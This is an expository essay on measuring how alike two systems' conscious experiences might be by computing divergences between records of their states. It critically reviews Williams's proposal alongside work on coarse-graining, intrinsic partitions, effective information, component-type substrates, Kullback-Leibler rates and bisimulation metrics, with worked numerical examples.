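# Measuring how alike two systems are by the divergence of their representations

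## What it means to call two systems alike

Two systems are qualitatively alike when they have similar conscious experiences. The systems may be two people, a person and an octopus, or a person and a machine. No existing instrument measures experience directly, so people have to judge likeness from other things, such as the systems' behaviour and makeup. Makeup includes both substance (what a system is made of) and structure (how its parts are organised and interact). People usually compare makeup loosely, by eye. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (Williams, 2024) proposes quantifying the comparison by recording the states of both systems at some level of detail and calculating how far the two records diverge.

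The phrase "qualitatively alike" can conflate whether a system has any experience at all with what its particular experiences are like. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán, Rosas and colleagues (2026) separate these two questions in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. An octopus might have experiences, but none that a human would recognise. A large measured difference in makeup between a system and a human could therefore mean that the system has strange experiences or none, and we could not tell which from the size of the difference.

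### The problem of other minds

This is an old difficulty in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces it to an asymmetry: we sometimes know directly what mental state we are in, but never what mental state someone else is in. This does not rule out knowledge of other people's minds, but it means we need some justification for inferring their mental states from our own.

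Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* presents John Stuart Mill's argument from analogy as the traditional answer to that problem. Mill argues that because you are a human like me, behave much as I do and use language as I do, and I have a mind, it is reasonable to suppose that you have one too. The argument relies on similarity in both makeup and behaviour. The usual objection is that it generalises from a sample of one. If one of two hundred similar cars on a freeway has a box of tissues on the front seat, we should not infer that the others carry tissues too.

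Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, replies that the objection mistakes how analogies work, and that an analogy can support an inference from a single instance. The tissue box example may show why. Four wheels and a steering column have nothing to do with tissues, whereas someone who has taken one clock apart and seen how the spring drives the hands can infer a good deal about another clock of the same build. The inference depends on having a reason to think that the shared features bear on the feature in question, and much less on the number of cases. The difficulty then becomes knowing which features bear on experience. Benham grants that his defence leaves some difficulties unresolved.

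According to the encyclopedia, the more common answer among philosophers is arguably inference to the best explanation, on which we should believe other people have minds because this explains their behaviour better than any rival account. I think this argument also depends on a system's makeup, though less openly, because the more a system's construction differs from ours, the easier it is to explain the same behaviour by some other mechanism.

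 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports little agreement about the solution, or even about whether there is a problem.

Neuroscientists look for neural correlates of consciousness, the brain processes that reliably accompany experience. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) points out that this approach is designed for the human brain and offers little guidance on artificial systems. Applying what they learn about the brain to another system requires a way to compare the two.

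### Williams's proposal in outline

Williams holds that behaviour and physical makeup together give strong evidence of whether two systems have similar experiences, though either can mislead. We can infer that a friend fidgeting in a restaurant is probably hungry because we fidget when we are hungry. But a language model may claim to be hungry when, in his view, there is no sense in which it could be, and a sleeping brain looks very much like a waking one to anyone without the right devices. Octopuses share our smallest levels of organisation, but their nervous systems and bodies are organised differently, so he concludes that they probably have some experience, of a quite different character. Machine learning models have almost no physical resemblance to us, and he doubts that their qualitative properties, if they have any, resemble ours.

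The formal part uses two maps. The map φ (phi) takes a physical system S to a representation φ(S), an observer's record of the system's state. In computer memory, for example, the voltage across a component varies continuously, and φ might return 0 below half a volt and 1 from half a volt upwards. Readings of 0.51 and 0.99 volts then both count as 1. Merging fine-grained states in this way is called coarse-graining.

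The map γ (gamma) takes these representations to the states of a computation. The seven bits 1000001 can stand for the number 65 or the letter A, depending on γ. For a system to implement a computation, γ must map at least one representation to each state of the computation, and each step in the computation must have a matching step that the representations can take. Williams also wants both maps to still hold under small disturbances of the system, but he doesn't define this condition formally.

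Behaviour, in this scheme, is what one compares through γ. Two machines of different construction that run the same program agree at that level. Makeup is what one compares through φ, and the measure of difference is

D[φ(X)||φ(Y)],

where X and Y are the two systems and D is a divergence: a number that is zero when two descriptions match and grows as they differ. Williams leaves the choice of D open. He expects no single correct measure, only a family of them, each giving slightly different information, and he warns that any representation only approximates the system behind it.

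It is not obvious that makeup, rather than behaviour, should be measured by a number. *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* (Cody and Beling, 2021), which belongs to a branch of systems theory that also separates structure from behaviour, does the reverse. It compares behaviours by distance, and structures by a yes-or-no test of whether a suitable map carries one system onto the other. Williams needs degrees of structural likeness because the octopus is supposed to fall somewhere between the friend and the machine.

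Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers also use "representation" to mean the pattern of activity that something, such as a face, produces inside a brain or network. This internal representation is easy to confuse with φ(S). Using a better scanner changes φ(S) but not the brain's internal representations. A brain scan of somebody looking at a face involves both. The grid of voxels (the small volumes into which the scanner divides the brain) is the observer's representation of the system, and the researcher hopes to find traces of an internal representation in it.

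Williams made the proposal in a single-author preprint in September 2024. In the abstract, he claims to demonstrate a method for estimating the difference in qualitative experience between two systems, but the paper only defines the measure and does not compute it for any pair of real systems. His formula would give the difference between two descriptions, and treating that as a difference in experience requires a further assumption. The preprint's public record shows no revision or journal publication, and nobody appears to have applied the measure or published a criticism of it.

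Hoel (2026) uses related reasoning in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, judging a system's potential for consciousness by its similarity to "anchor points". The human brain is one anchor point, and an alien brain with biological neurons and much the same architecture would be close to it. A lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output in a single step, is an anchor point at the other end, however intelligently it behaves. Hoel does not cite Williams and leaves the measurement of distances between systems to future research.

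### The measuring tools

To describe how a system changes over time, Williams uses a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that a system in one state moves next to each other state. His example has two states:

| | Next state 0 | Next state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Now in state 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Now in state 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 1. From state 0 the system moves to state 1 nine times in ten, and from state 1 it stays there four times in five. Over a long run it spends about 82% of its time in state 1. Williams uses probabilities for both real randomness in a system and an observer's uncertainty about it. The table does not distinguish the two, so an entry of 0.9 could describe an unreliable component or a perfectly regular one whose states the observer has recorded too coarsely.

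We compare two systems of this kind by comparing their rows. In the system above, which we call X, the row for state 0 is (0.1, 0.9). A second system, Y, is equally likely to stay in state 0 or move to the other state, so its row is (0.5, 0.5). We need to measure how different these two rows are.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard answer in statistics. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

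D_KL(P||Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

For each outcome one divides its probability under P by its probability under Q, takes the logarithm, and weights the result by the probability under P. With X's row as P and Y's as Q, this gives

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ −0.232 + 0.763 = 0.531 bits.

A bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Someone who watches X and wonders whether it might be Y gains, on average, about half a bit of evidence that it is X each time the system takes a step from state 0. If Y's row is P instead, the divergence is 0.737 bits. If P allows an outcome to which Q gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite. Williams never names this measure, but he uses the customary double-bar notation for it.

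He names the earth mover's distance instead. Each distribution is like a set of heaps of earth, one per state, and the distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other. Work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. Turning X's row into Y's means moving 0.4 of the probability from state 1 to state 0, so the distance is 0.4 if the states are one unit apart and 1.2 if they are three units apart.

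To use the earth mover's distance, someone has to decide how far apart the states are, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't require. This extra information can be useful. Suppose three components always sit at 0, 1 and 5 volts respectively. The earth mover's distance from the first is 1 volt to the second and 5 volts to the third. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both cases, so it doesn't show that the second is closer to the first than the third is. But states that are close in volts may not be close in anything that experience depends on.

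Many divergences are not metrics, which are distances in the ordinary sense. A metric is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The earth mover's distance is a metric whenever the distances between the states form one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, as shown above, and it also violates the triangle inequality. For example, a third system, W, with the row (0.25, 0.75), lies between X and Y. The divergence is 0.208 bits from Y to W and 0.133 from W to X. The total of 0.341 is less than half the 0.737 bits from Y directly to X. The earth mover's distances for the same two steps are 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 0.4, the direct distance from Y to X.

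This matters for arguments that proceed by steps, say from humans to apes, from apes to monkeys and on to more distant animals. With a metric, the distance from humans to monkeys can be no larger than the distance from humans to apes plus the distance from apes to monkeys. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does not guarantee this. Its lack of symmetry is perhaps less troubling here, since such comparisons usually take humans as the fixed reference point.

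### Which resemblances count

None of these tools settles what to record about a system in the first place, and the main theories of consciousness give different advice.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever material plays that role. For a functionalist, a difference in material that leaves the relevant organisation intact should not add to the divergence. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which is critical of functionalism, credits the computational form of the view mainly to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued for it in the 1960s and 1970s and later gave it up. Computational functionalism does not by itself settle whether digital machines can be conscious, because a computational functionalist may hold that the required computation must be analog, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) observes.

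Biological naturalists, such as Seth in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, hold that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On this view, a record that omits the features of life omits what matters most. *From Maps to Metabolism* defends a strict version, in which the crucial feature is that an organism's metabolism produces and maintains all of its own components, and a system either has this closure or lacks it. If that is right, a graded measure of likeness could be badly misleading, because two systems might be close on every recorded quantity although only one of them is alive.

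Integrated information theory (IIT) ties the quality of experience to a system's cause-effect structure, meaning the ways its parts, alone and in combination, constrain one another's states. Williams lists IIT among the computational accounts, but it fits poorly there. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), IIT allows two systems to have different cause-effect structures even if they have identical inputs and outputs and identical transitions between whole-system states. If a transition matrix treats each whole state as a bare label, it would be the same for both systems. The divergence between their matrices would then be zero, even though their experiences could differ under IIT.

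## Choosing how to represent a physical system

A divergence compares two records, so it can't be calculated until someone decides which physical differences count as differences of state. In his voltage example, Williams sets the threshold between "off" and "on" at 0.5 volts, but he notes that an observer could set it at 0.25 volts instead. Two observers can therefore agree on the voltages and disagree about whether two machines match. Suppose a component in one machine sits at 0.3 volts and its counterpart in another sits at 0.9. With the higher threshold, the first is off and the second is on, so the machines differ, but with the lower threshold both are on, so the machines match. If the second component sits at 0.1 volts instead, the machines match under the higher threshold and differ under the lower one.

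The threshold also affects how a system appears to change. If a component alternates between 0.3 and 0.9 volts at each step, an observer whose threshold lies between those values sees it change state every time, so "on" always leads to "off" in that observer's transition matrix. An observer whose threshold is below 0.3 volts always sees the component as on, so "on" always leads to "on". The Kullback-Leibler divergence between those two rows is infinite, although both describe the same component.

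### Which states, and what they mean

Williams uses the term structural ambiguity when more than one φ can divide the same system into states. Semiotic ambiguity concerns γ, which determines what the states mean once an observer has chosen them. He illustrates semiotic ambiguity with a block of memory holding six groups of seven bits, and an operation that switches on one particular bit in each group. If the bits are pixels, the operation thickens the left-hand stroke of a letter N. If each group encodes a letter, it turns AQIECA into lower case, and if each group encodes a number, it adds 32 to each number. A programmer might instead treat the bits as separate true-or-false settings, one of which has become true in each group. Observers who agree about every voltage can therefore disagree about which of these computations took place.

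Only structural ambiguity affects D[φ(X)||φ(Y)] directly, because γ does not appear in the formula. Williams criticizes computational theories of consciousness for fixing γ but leaving φ open. He proposes to fix both, and to tie each state in the record to a physical fact such as a range of voltages. Without that tie, an observer who lost track of which voltages each label stood for could swap two labels and conclude that a system differs from itself. In the two-state system X from the previous section, the row for state 0 was (0.1, 0.9). Swapping the labels changes this row to (0.8, 0.2), and the divergence from the old row to the new one is 1.65 bits.

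Fixing φ removes the ambiguity but, as Williams accepts, doesn't show that the chosen φ is the right one. He suggests choosing φ empirically, by looking for physical features that qualitatively similar systems share. This might work among people, who can describe their experiences to one another. For an octopus or a machine it looks circular, because the comparison was supposed to tell us whether the system is qualitatively similar to us.

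### Putnam's triviality argument

Williams also argues that every closed physical system fits several computational descriptions that contradict one another. If a rule correctly describes a system of N binary symbols, we can extend it beyond the Nth symbol by repeating it, or by repeating it with every result reversed. Both extensions agree with everything the system does. They contradict each other only about symbols the system does not have, so the inconsistency is fairly harmless.

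Putnam's 1988 claim, as reported in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), is much more damaging. He claimed that, under a suitable mapping, every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. The mapping is chosen after the event. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and we want it to run a program that alternates between states A and B. If we let A mean "p₁ or p₃" and B mean "p₂ or p₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. A more complicated program only needs a longer list of assignments. With the same freedom in choosing φ, an observer could make an hour of a rock's states match an hour of a brain's, and the two records would not diverge at all.

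David Chalmers appealed to counterfactuals in his 1996 reply. He argued that to implement a computation, a system must also be disposed to make the right transitions in circumstances that never arise. A calculator that displays 5 after someone enters 2 + 3 would have displayed 6 after 2 + 4. The list for the rock covers a single run and doesn't specify what the rock would have done if somebody had warmed it at the second step. A transition matrix already requires some of this information because it needs a row for every state, including those the system never enters. An observer who has watched only one run has no basis for filling in the rows for states that did not occur.

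Counterfactuals alone may not be enough. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, imagine a system with many internal states and an observer who groups them so that the groups follow some computation across all the relevant inputs. They would say that this system implements the computation. But the groups come from the observer's code, so if someone disturbs the system directly, the coded "states" need not respond as the computation's states should.

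### Partitions that belong to the system

Kanai and Ma therefore ask for an *intrinsic* partition. A partition divides a system's physical states into groups, or cells, and so does the same job as φ. It is intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

1. Physical causes within the system's boundary support the transitions between cells.
2. Admissible interventions, such as stimulating or clamping a part, change the transitions and the readouts in systematic, lawful ways.
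3. The resulting structure stays the same when someone renames the variables and leaves the relations between them intact.
4. Causal role distinguishes one cell from another, and an observer's interpretation does not.
5. The present cell, the intervention and the incoming input together determine the next cell. This is dynamical closure, or lumpability.

According to Kanai and Ma, an arbitrary mapping of a rock fails because interventions on the rock have no lawful effect on the supposed computational states. The conditions can also help set the voltage thresholds. Suppose the next gate responds to 0.3 volts exactly as it does to 0, and switches only at 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 then counts both 0.3 and 0.9 volts as "on" although they affect the next gate differently, so knowing that the component is "on" isn't enough to predict what happens next. A threshold of 0.5 avoids this. The way the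 circuit works therefore determines where the higher range begins, although calling that range 1 or 0 is still a matter of convention.

Kanai and Ma work out closure only for deterministic systems and leave its extension to random ones open. For transition matrices, closure usually requires all the states in a cell to have the same probability of moving to every other cell. Suppose a system has states a, b and c, and whether it is in a or b, it moves to c with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is. An observer can merge a and b into a state m, because the probability of moving from m to c is 0.5 whether the system is in a or b.

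Now suppose that b leads to c with probability 0.1. The chance of moving from m to c is then 0.5 or 0.1, and an observer cannot tell which from the merged record. If the system is equally likely to start in a or b, the chance is 0.3 at the first step. A system that has not moved to c by then is more likely to have been in b, so the chance falls to 0.24 at the second step and 0.19 at the third. No single entry in a transition matrix can describe this changing chance. An observer who mostly saw the system in a would estimate the row for m as roughly (0.5, 0.5), and one who mostly saw it in b as roughly (0.9, 0.1). Both rows describe the same system, but the divergence from the first to the second is 0.737 bits.

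Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the five conditions do not determine a single level of detail. In the version of the chain where a and b each lead to c half the time, both the full record and the merged one are closed. The choice between them can determine the result of a comparison. Suppose a second system differs from the first only in that it switches between a and b when the first would stay in the same state. The merged records of the two systems are identical, so the divergence is zero. In the full records, the rows for a are (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. Which result is right depends on whether the difference between a and b matters to experience. Kanai and Ma treat that as a separate question from whether a partition is intrinsic.

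*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, also by Ma and Kanai, is more explicit about what the theorist contributes. It distinguishes labelling a system from choosing its boundary, variables and interventions. Labels cannot be wrong, because changing them does not change the system's predicted behaviour. In an example borrowed from Lerchner, a critic of computational theories of consciousness, a single run of voltages in a circuit can stand for Beethoven's Fifth, the same piece backwards and upside down, or a series of stock prices. The choice of variables can be wrong, because a scientist who describes the brain by firing rates may predict different effects of stimulation from one who uses membrane potentials, and an experiment may contradict either prediction. Ma and Kanai think that once these choices are made, the system's own dynamics can determine the level of detail.

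A critic could reply that choosing which interventions to allow is just another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that an alphabet makes no predictions that could fail. This seems right, but it shows only that evidence can rule out some partitions. They concede that the data do not determine a unique one.

### Selecting by divergence or by effective information

Williams offers two rules for choosing a representation from a set of candidates. One is to take the candidate that diverges least from some reference representation φₓ, typically a more detailed one:

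φ* = arg min D[φᵢ(S)||φₓ(S)].

Suppose the detailed record consists of three readings, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 volts, and that "off" stands for 0 volts and "on" for 1. A threshold of 0.5 turns the readings into off, off, on, with errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 volts, an average of about 0.17. A threshold of 0.25 gives off, on, on, with an average error of 0.30, so the rule favors 0.5. Adding a level at 0.5 volts reduces the average error to about 0.13, and keeping the original readings reduces it to zero. The rule is therefore useful for choosing among records of similar coarseness, but it cannot determine how coarse a record should be, so somebody still has to choose φₓ.

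The other rule is to maximise effective information, which can favour a coarser record. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines it for a system with n states as

EI(S) = (1/n) Σ D_KL(S_F | do(S = sᵢ) || E_D).

The expression do(S = sᵢ) means that an experimenter sets the system to state sᵢ, and S_F is the distribution over the states that follow. E_D is the average of these distributions when the experimenter uses every state equally often. Effective information is therefore high when each present state leads to a distinctive future. It is 2 bits, the most that four states allow, if each of four states leads with certainty to a different state. It is zero if every state leads to every state with equal probability, or if all states lead to the same state. For Williams's system X it is about 0.014 bits, because X behaves nearly the same way from either of its states.

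Hoel's main example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, while the eighth state always leads to itself. The full record has about 0.54 bits of effective information out of a possible 3. If we merge the first seven states into one, we get two states, each of which always leads to itself, and effective information rises to 1 bit. The merged record drops only distinctions that don't affect what happens next. Hoel calls this kind of gain causal emergence.

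Williams describes his second rule as maximising effective information, but his formula uses the symbol *eff*. In Hoel's paper, that symbol stands for effectiveness, which is effective information divided by its maximum for n states, log₂ n. The two measures can rank representations differently. A system that cycles through four states in a fixed order has 2 bits of effective information and an effectiveness of 1. If we merge the first state with the third and the second with the fourth, the record alternates between two states. Its effective information falls to 1 bit but its effectiveness is still 1, so only maximising effective information selects the four-state record over the two-state one.

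The main objection is that it can be unclear what intervening on a merged state means. Suppose we change Hoel's example so that the seventh state leads to the eighth one time in ten. The first seven states no longer meet the closure condition, but the merged record still has more effective information than the full one, 0.95 bits against 0.52. An experimenter who sets the system to "one of the first seven" will now get different results depending on whether the state is the seventh. Hoel's definition averages over the possibilities. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of his paper, argues that this leaves interventions on the merged states seriously ambiguous. It adds that the order in which one leaves out variables and merges states can change the resulting model.

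*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a simple example of the ambiguity. Suppose X₁ influences Y₁, Y₂ influences X₂, and an observer records only the average of the two X variables and the average of the two Y variables. Raising the X average through X₁ changes the Y average, but raising it through X₂ does not. Someone who could act only on X₁ and Y₁ would conclude that X causes Y, while someone who could act only on X₂ and Y₂ would conclude that Y causes X. The same ambiguity can arise in brain scans, because each voxel averages over many neurons.

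Setting the system to each state equally often is also a choice. Hoel compares it to a randomised trial, which separates what a cause does from how often it occurs. The drawback is that a state a brain almost never enters gets the same weight as one it is in most of the time.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, reports that Comolatti and Hoel also found causal emergence under many other measures of causation. This supports the idea that coarse descriptions can be better ones, but the measures may still disagree about which description is best. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that criteria of this sort can rank the same system differently. They conclude that optimising makes the result less dependent on the observer only after someone has chosen the property to optimise and the candidates to consider, and even then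 there may be no single best candidate.

### Substrate as a set of component types

Another approach is to list what a system is built from. Głażewski (2025), in *A Set of Component Types as a Substrate for Intelligent Systems*, defines a substrate as the set of all types of components that perform elementary functions in a system. A component is the smallest part that matters to the system's organisation, such as a logic gate in a computer or a neuron in a brain. The set is unordered and doesn't include the number of components of each type, because Głażewski treats all relations between components as part of the system's organisation.

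He describes each type by what it does. A NAND gate takes two binary inputs and outputs 0 only if both are 1. A computer made only of NAND gates has the substrate {NAND}, and one made of AND, OR and NOT gates has the substrate {AND, OR, NOT}. A simplified neuron takes many inputs, each either excitatory or inhibitory, and gives one output.

Głażewski leaves a full method of comparison to future work, but his definition already has surprising consequences. A pocket calculator and a data centre have identical computational substrates if they use the same kinds of gate. Gates on glass count the same as gates on silicon, because the material affects the description only through what the component does. Likewise, an artificial neuron with exactly the function of a biological one would be a component of the same type. Williams, who wants substance itself to count, could hardly accept this, and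 neither could a biological naturalist.

A natural measure of similarity between two such sets is the number of types they share divided by the number that appear in either. An ordinary computer with AND, OR and NOT gates would then have a similarity of three quarters to a computer that also has a hardware source of true randomness. Its similarity to a NAND-only computer would be zero, although both could run all the same programs. Głażewski accepts that the ordinary and NAND-only computers differ in makeup, because their gates have to be wired differently to do the same task. But the same types of component can also form quite different structures. A waking brain and a sleeping one have the same substrate in Głażewski's sense, so comparing only component types would leave out much of what Williams wants to compare.

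Applying the definition also requires deciding what counts as one type. In Głażewski's notation, an AND gate with two inputs and one with eight are different types. He cites an estimate that a single Purkinje cell, a kind of neuron, can have up to 175,000 synapses in a rat's cerebellum. If a neuron's type depends on its number of synapses, two rats will share few types of Purkinje cell, and a rat's substrate may change when it grows a synapse. If the number doesn't affect the type, the two rats can have identical substrates.

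### What remains a free choice

An observer who accepts all these constraints still has to decide where a system ends. Głażewski allows one substrate for the parts of a computer that process information and a larger one for the whole machine, including its keys and timing crystal. Similarly, an observer studying an animal has to decide whether to record only the brain or the body as well, and some theories of consciousness require the body.

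The observer also has to decide what to measure. Both of Williams's rules choose among representations that somebody has already proposed, so neither can make up for a quantity, such as metabolic activity, that all those representations omit. Practical limits restrict the choice further, since a neuroscientist may have only voxel-level data.

One could choose the level of detail with the most effective information, or follow integrated information theory and choose the level at which integration is greatest. Ma and Kanai concede that this choice depends on what one takes consciousness to be. The measure of likeness therefore cannot be neutral between theories of consciousness, because it relies on one of them to set the level of detail.

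Most of these rules also consider one system at a time, whereas Williams's formula applies the same φ to both. The representation that best suits a brain may suit a chip poorly. The observer must then either use that representation for both anyway, or give each system its own and find a way to match their states.

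## Measuring divergence when states can be paired

Divergence is easiest to measure when the same representation suits both systems and each state of one system has a counterpart in the other. Two machines of the same design meet these conditions, and perhaps two human brains in the same scanner do too. The example in this section compares the earlier system X with a new system, Y, which differs from X only in what happens after state 0.

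| | X moves to 0 | X moves to 1 | Y moves to 0 | Y moves to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From state 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| From state 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Over a long run, X spends about 18% of its time in state 0 and Y about 22%.

### From single states to whole systems

Williams builds his measure up from single states. He treats each state as a string of bits, and takes the distance between two states to be the earth mover's distance between their strings:

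D_s[s_b||s_a] = EMD(s_b, s_a).

This compares the two systems at one instant and leaves out what they do next.

The next formula adds a term for where each state leads:

D_Ts[s_b||s_a] = D_s[s_b||s_a] + (1/N) Σᵢ D_s[T_bi sᵢ || T_ai sᵢ].

Here N is the number of states, and T_bi is the probability of moving from s_b to the i-th state. Two states with identical strings can now have a nonzero distance, because one may usually lead to activity and the other to rest. In the example, states with the same label have the same string, so the first term is zero. We can compare where they lead by taking the earth mover's distance between their rows of transition probabilities, with the two states one unit apart. This distance is 0.2 for state 0 and 0 for state 1.

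To get from states to systems, Williams takes a weighted sum:

D_S[φ_b||φ_a] = Σᵢ P(s_a, s_b) D_Ts[s_b||s_a],

where s_a and s_b are the i-th states of the two systems and P(s_a, s_b) is the probability of finding both. Common states therefore count for more than rare ones. If X and Y run independently, they are both in state 0 on about 4% of steps, so the sum is 0.04 × 0.2, or about 0.008.

If the two records have different numbers of states, they can't be paired directly. Williams then uses a model M to translate one record into the terms of the other:

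D_M[φ_a||φ_b] = D_S[M[φ_a]||φ_b].

He suggests a hidden Markov model, in which unobserved states produce the observed ones with certain probabilities. A much simpler M would work for the three-state chain in the previous section, where a and b each led to c half the time. It would merge a and b, so we could compare the result with a two-state system.

The last formula adds up the divergences at several levels of description:

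D_L[S₂||S₁] = Σ D_S[φᵢ(S₂)||φᵢ(S₁)],

with one term for each φᵢ in a chosen set of levels L, such as molecules, cells and organs. Williams's octopus would score close to a human at the smallest levels and further away at the larger ones.

### Faults in the formulas

The first problem is the distance between strings. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes the transport problem behind the earth mover's distance. The amount leaving each source must equal its supply and the amount reaching each destination must equal its demand, so total supply must equal total demand. If each 1 in a string is a unit of earth, strings with different numbers of 1s break this rule. Williams's example breaks it because capital A is 1000001 and small a is 1100001. In the two-state example, the string 0 contains no earth. We could scale each string so that its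 1s add up to one unit, but we can't do this for a string of zeros.

The ground distance, which is how far earth has to move from one place to another, is another problem. If it depends on position in the string, then 1000000 is closer to 0100000 than to 0000001. That may be reasonable for a row of pixels, but not for seven unrelated true-or-false settings. We could avoid both problems by counting the positions where two strings differ, which puts A and a at a distance of 1.

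Another fault is that the term for where each state leads shrinks as the record becomes more detailed, because it is divided by N even though the probabilities in a row already add up to 1. Strings of seven bits give 128 possible states. Suppose two matching states lead with certainty to different strings, each containing a single 1. If every 1 that appears or disappears counts as one unit, the term is 2/128, or about 0.016, whereas a single differing bit in the present states would count as 1. Comparing whole rows, as in the example above, avoids this imbalance.

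The weights P(s_a, s_b) can also make the divergence zero for two systems that disagree at every step. Suppose one system settles permanently in state 0 and the other in state 1. They are never in like-labelled states at the same time, so in the long run both weights are zero. For X and Y, the weights add up to only 0.68 if the systems run independently. A simple remedy is to weight each pair of states by the average time the two systems spend in them. This gives a divergence of about 0.04 for X and Y, and the two systems in opposite states generally no longer come out as identical, because their rows now count toward the divergence.

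The result also depends on how the states are numbered, because Williams pairs the i-th state of one system with the i-th state of the other. If we swap Y's labels, its rows become (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). They now differ from X's rows by 0.7 and 0.5, and the weighted sum rises from 0.008 to 0.19, although Y has not changed. Tying states to voltages, as Williams proposes, prevents such a swap between two electronic systems, but no comparable fact determines which state of a transistor matches a silent neuron. We could try every pairing and keep the smallest result, but two systems with just ten states each have 3,628,800 possible pairings. The next section covers measures that don't need a pairing.

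The model M also makes a low divergence hard to interpret. If we could choose M freely enough, we could make almost any record match almost any other, much as Putnam's mapping makes a rock run a program. A low divergence might then reflect M's flexibility rather than any resemblance between the systems. Testing M on data not used to fit it would help, but we would still have to decide how complicated M may be.

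Finally, Williams adds divergences on the grounds that they are all "in the same units (bits)". But the earth mover's distance is in units of the ground distance, since the total amount of earth is 1. If the states are voltages, the result is in volts. Perhaps the confusion comes from the two meanings of "bit". A and a differ in one binary digit, but telling them apart doesn't necessarily yield one bit of information.

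The units matter most in the sum over levels. Expressing one level in millivolts instead of volts would multiply its contribution by a thousand and could make it outweigh all the other levels. The sum can also count a difference more than once, because a difference between two organs is also a difference between their cells. A comparison over ten closely spaced levels would therefore usually give a larger total than one over three. Totals for different pairs of systems are comparable only if the levels and their weights are the same. The choice of weights determines how much substance counts relative to large-scale organisation.

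### The Kullback-Leibler rate

A measure that really is in bits is the Kullback-Leibler rate. We take the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each pair of rows and weight it by the fraction of time that the first system spends in that state:

rate = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Here πᵢ is the fraction of time X spends in state i, and pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ are the probabilities that X and Y move from state i to state j. The rows for state 1 are identical and contribute nothing. For state 0, the divergence is

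0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.168 bits.

X is in state 0 about 18% of the time, so the rate is about 0.03 bits a step. On average, the odds in favour of X double about every 33 steps and grow a thousandfold in about 330. When we observe Y instead, the rate is about 0.05 bits a step.

The weights here come from one system alone, so the problem with P(s_a, s_b) disappears. The rate still depends on the labels, and swapping Y's labels raises it from 0.03 to 0.93 bits. Like the divergence, the rate can also be infinite, if X keeps making a transition that is impossible for Y.

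The Kullback-Leibler rate depends on how quickly the evidence accumulates, and any rate above zero is enough to distinguish the systems eventually. *Bisimilarity Distances for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2018) treats two states as indistinguishable when they give the same probabilities to all infinite sequences of outputs. For other pairs of states, it uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to the same event. X and Y have a Kullback-Leibler rate of 0.03 bits, but their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because one can almost certainly tell from a long enough record which system produced it.

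### Bisimulation metrics

Williams's second formula gives a distance of zero between state 1 of X and state 1 of Y because the two states have the same string and the same row. But each leads to state 0 one time in five, and X and Y behave differently from there. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only one step.

Bisimulation metrics solve this problem by treating two states as close if their outputs are close and they lead to states that are themselves close. This recursive definition gives a set of equations that we can solve. According to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024), Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden introduced these metrics in 1999, using logical formulas that take numerical values. They defined the distance between two states as the largest difference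 in any formula's value between the two. Van Breugel and Worrell later showed that the same distance is the solution of a fixed-point equation, in which the distance appears on both sides.

Starting in 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup adapted the metrics to decision processes so that they could merge nearly equivalent states. Exact bisimulation, the yes-or-no relation behind the metrics, requires probabilities to match exactly. They objected that a tiny error in an estimated probability could then separate two states that are the same for practical purposes.

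For systems like X and Y, where each state's label is also its output, a simple version of the rule is:

- If the outputs of two states differ, the distance is 1.
- If the outputs are the same, the distance is 0.9 times the average distance between the next states, under the best possible matching of those next states.

The factor 0.9 is the discount, which makes later differences count for less. A matching, or coupling, gives a probability to each pair of next states while leaving each system's own probabilities unchanged. From state 0, X and Y can both move to 0 with probability 0.1 and both to 1 with probability 0.7. In the remaining 0.2, X moves to 1 while Y moves to 0, which costs a full unit. From state 1, their rows are the same and their moves can match perfectly. If u is the distance between the two 0 states and v the distance between the two 1 states, then

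u = 0.9 × (0.1u + 0.7v + 0.2)

v = 0.9 × (0.2u + 0.8v).

The solution is u ≈ 0.36 and v ≈ 0.23, so the two 1 states are some distance apart, although they look identical one step ahead.

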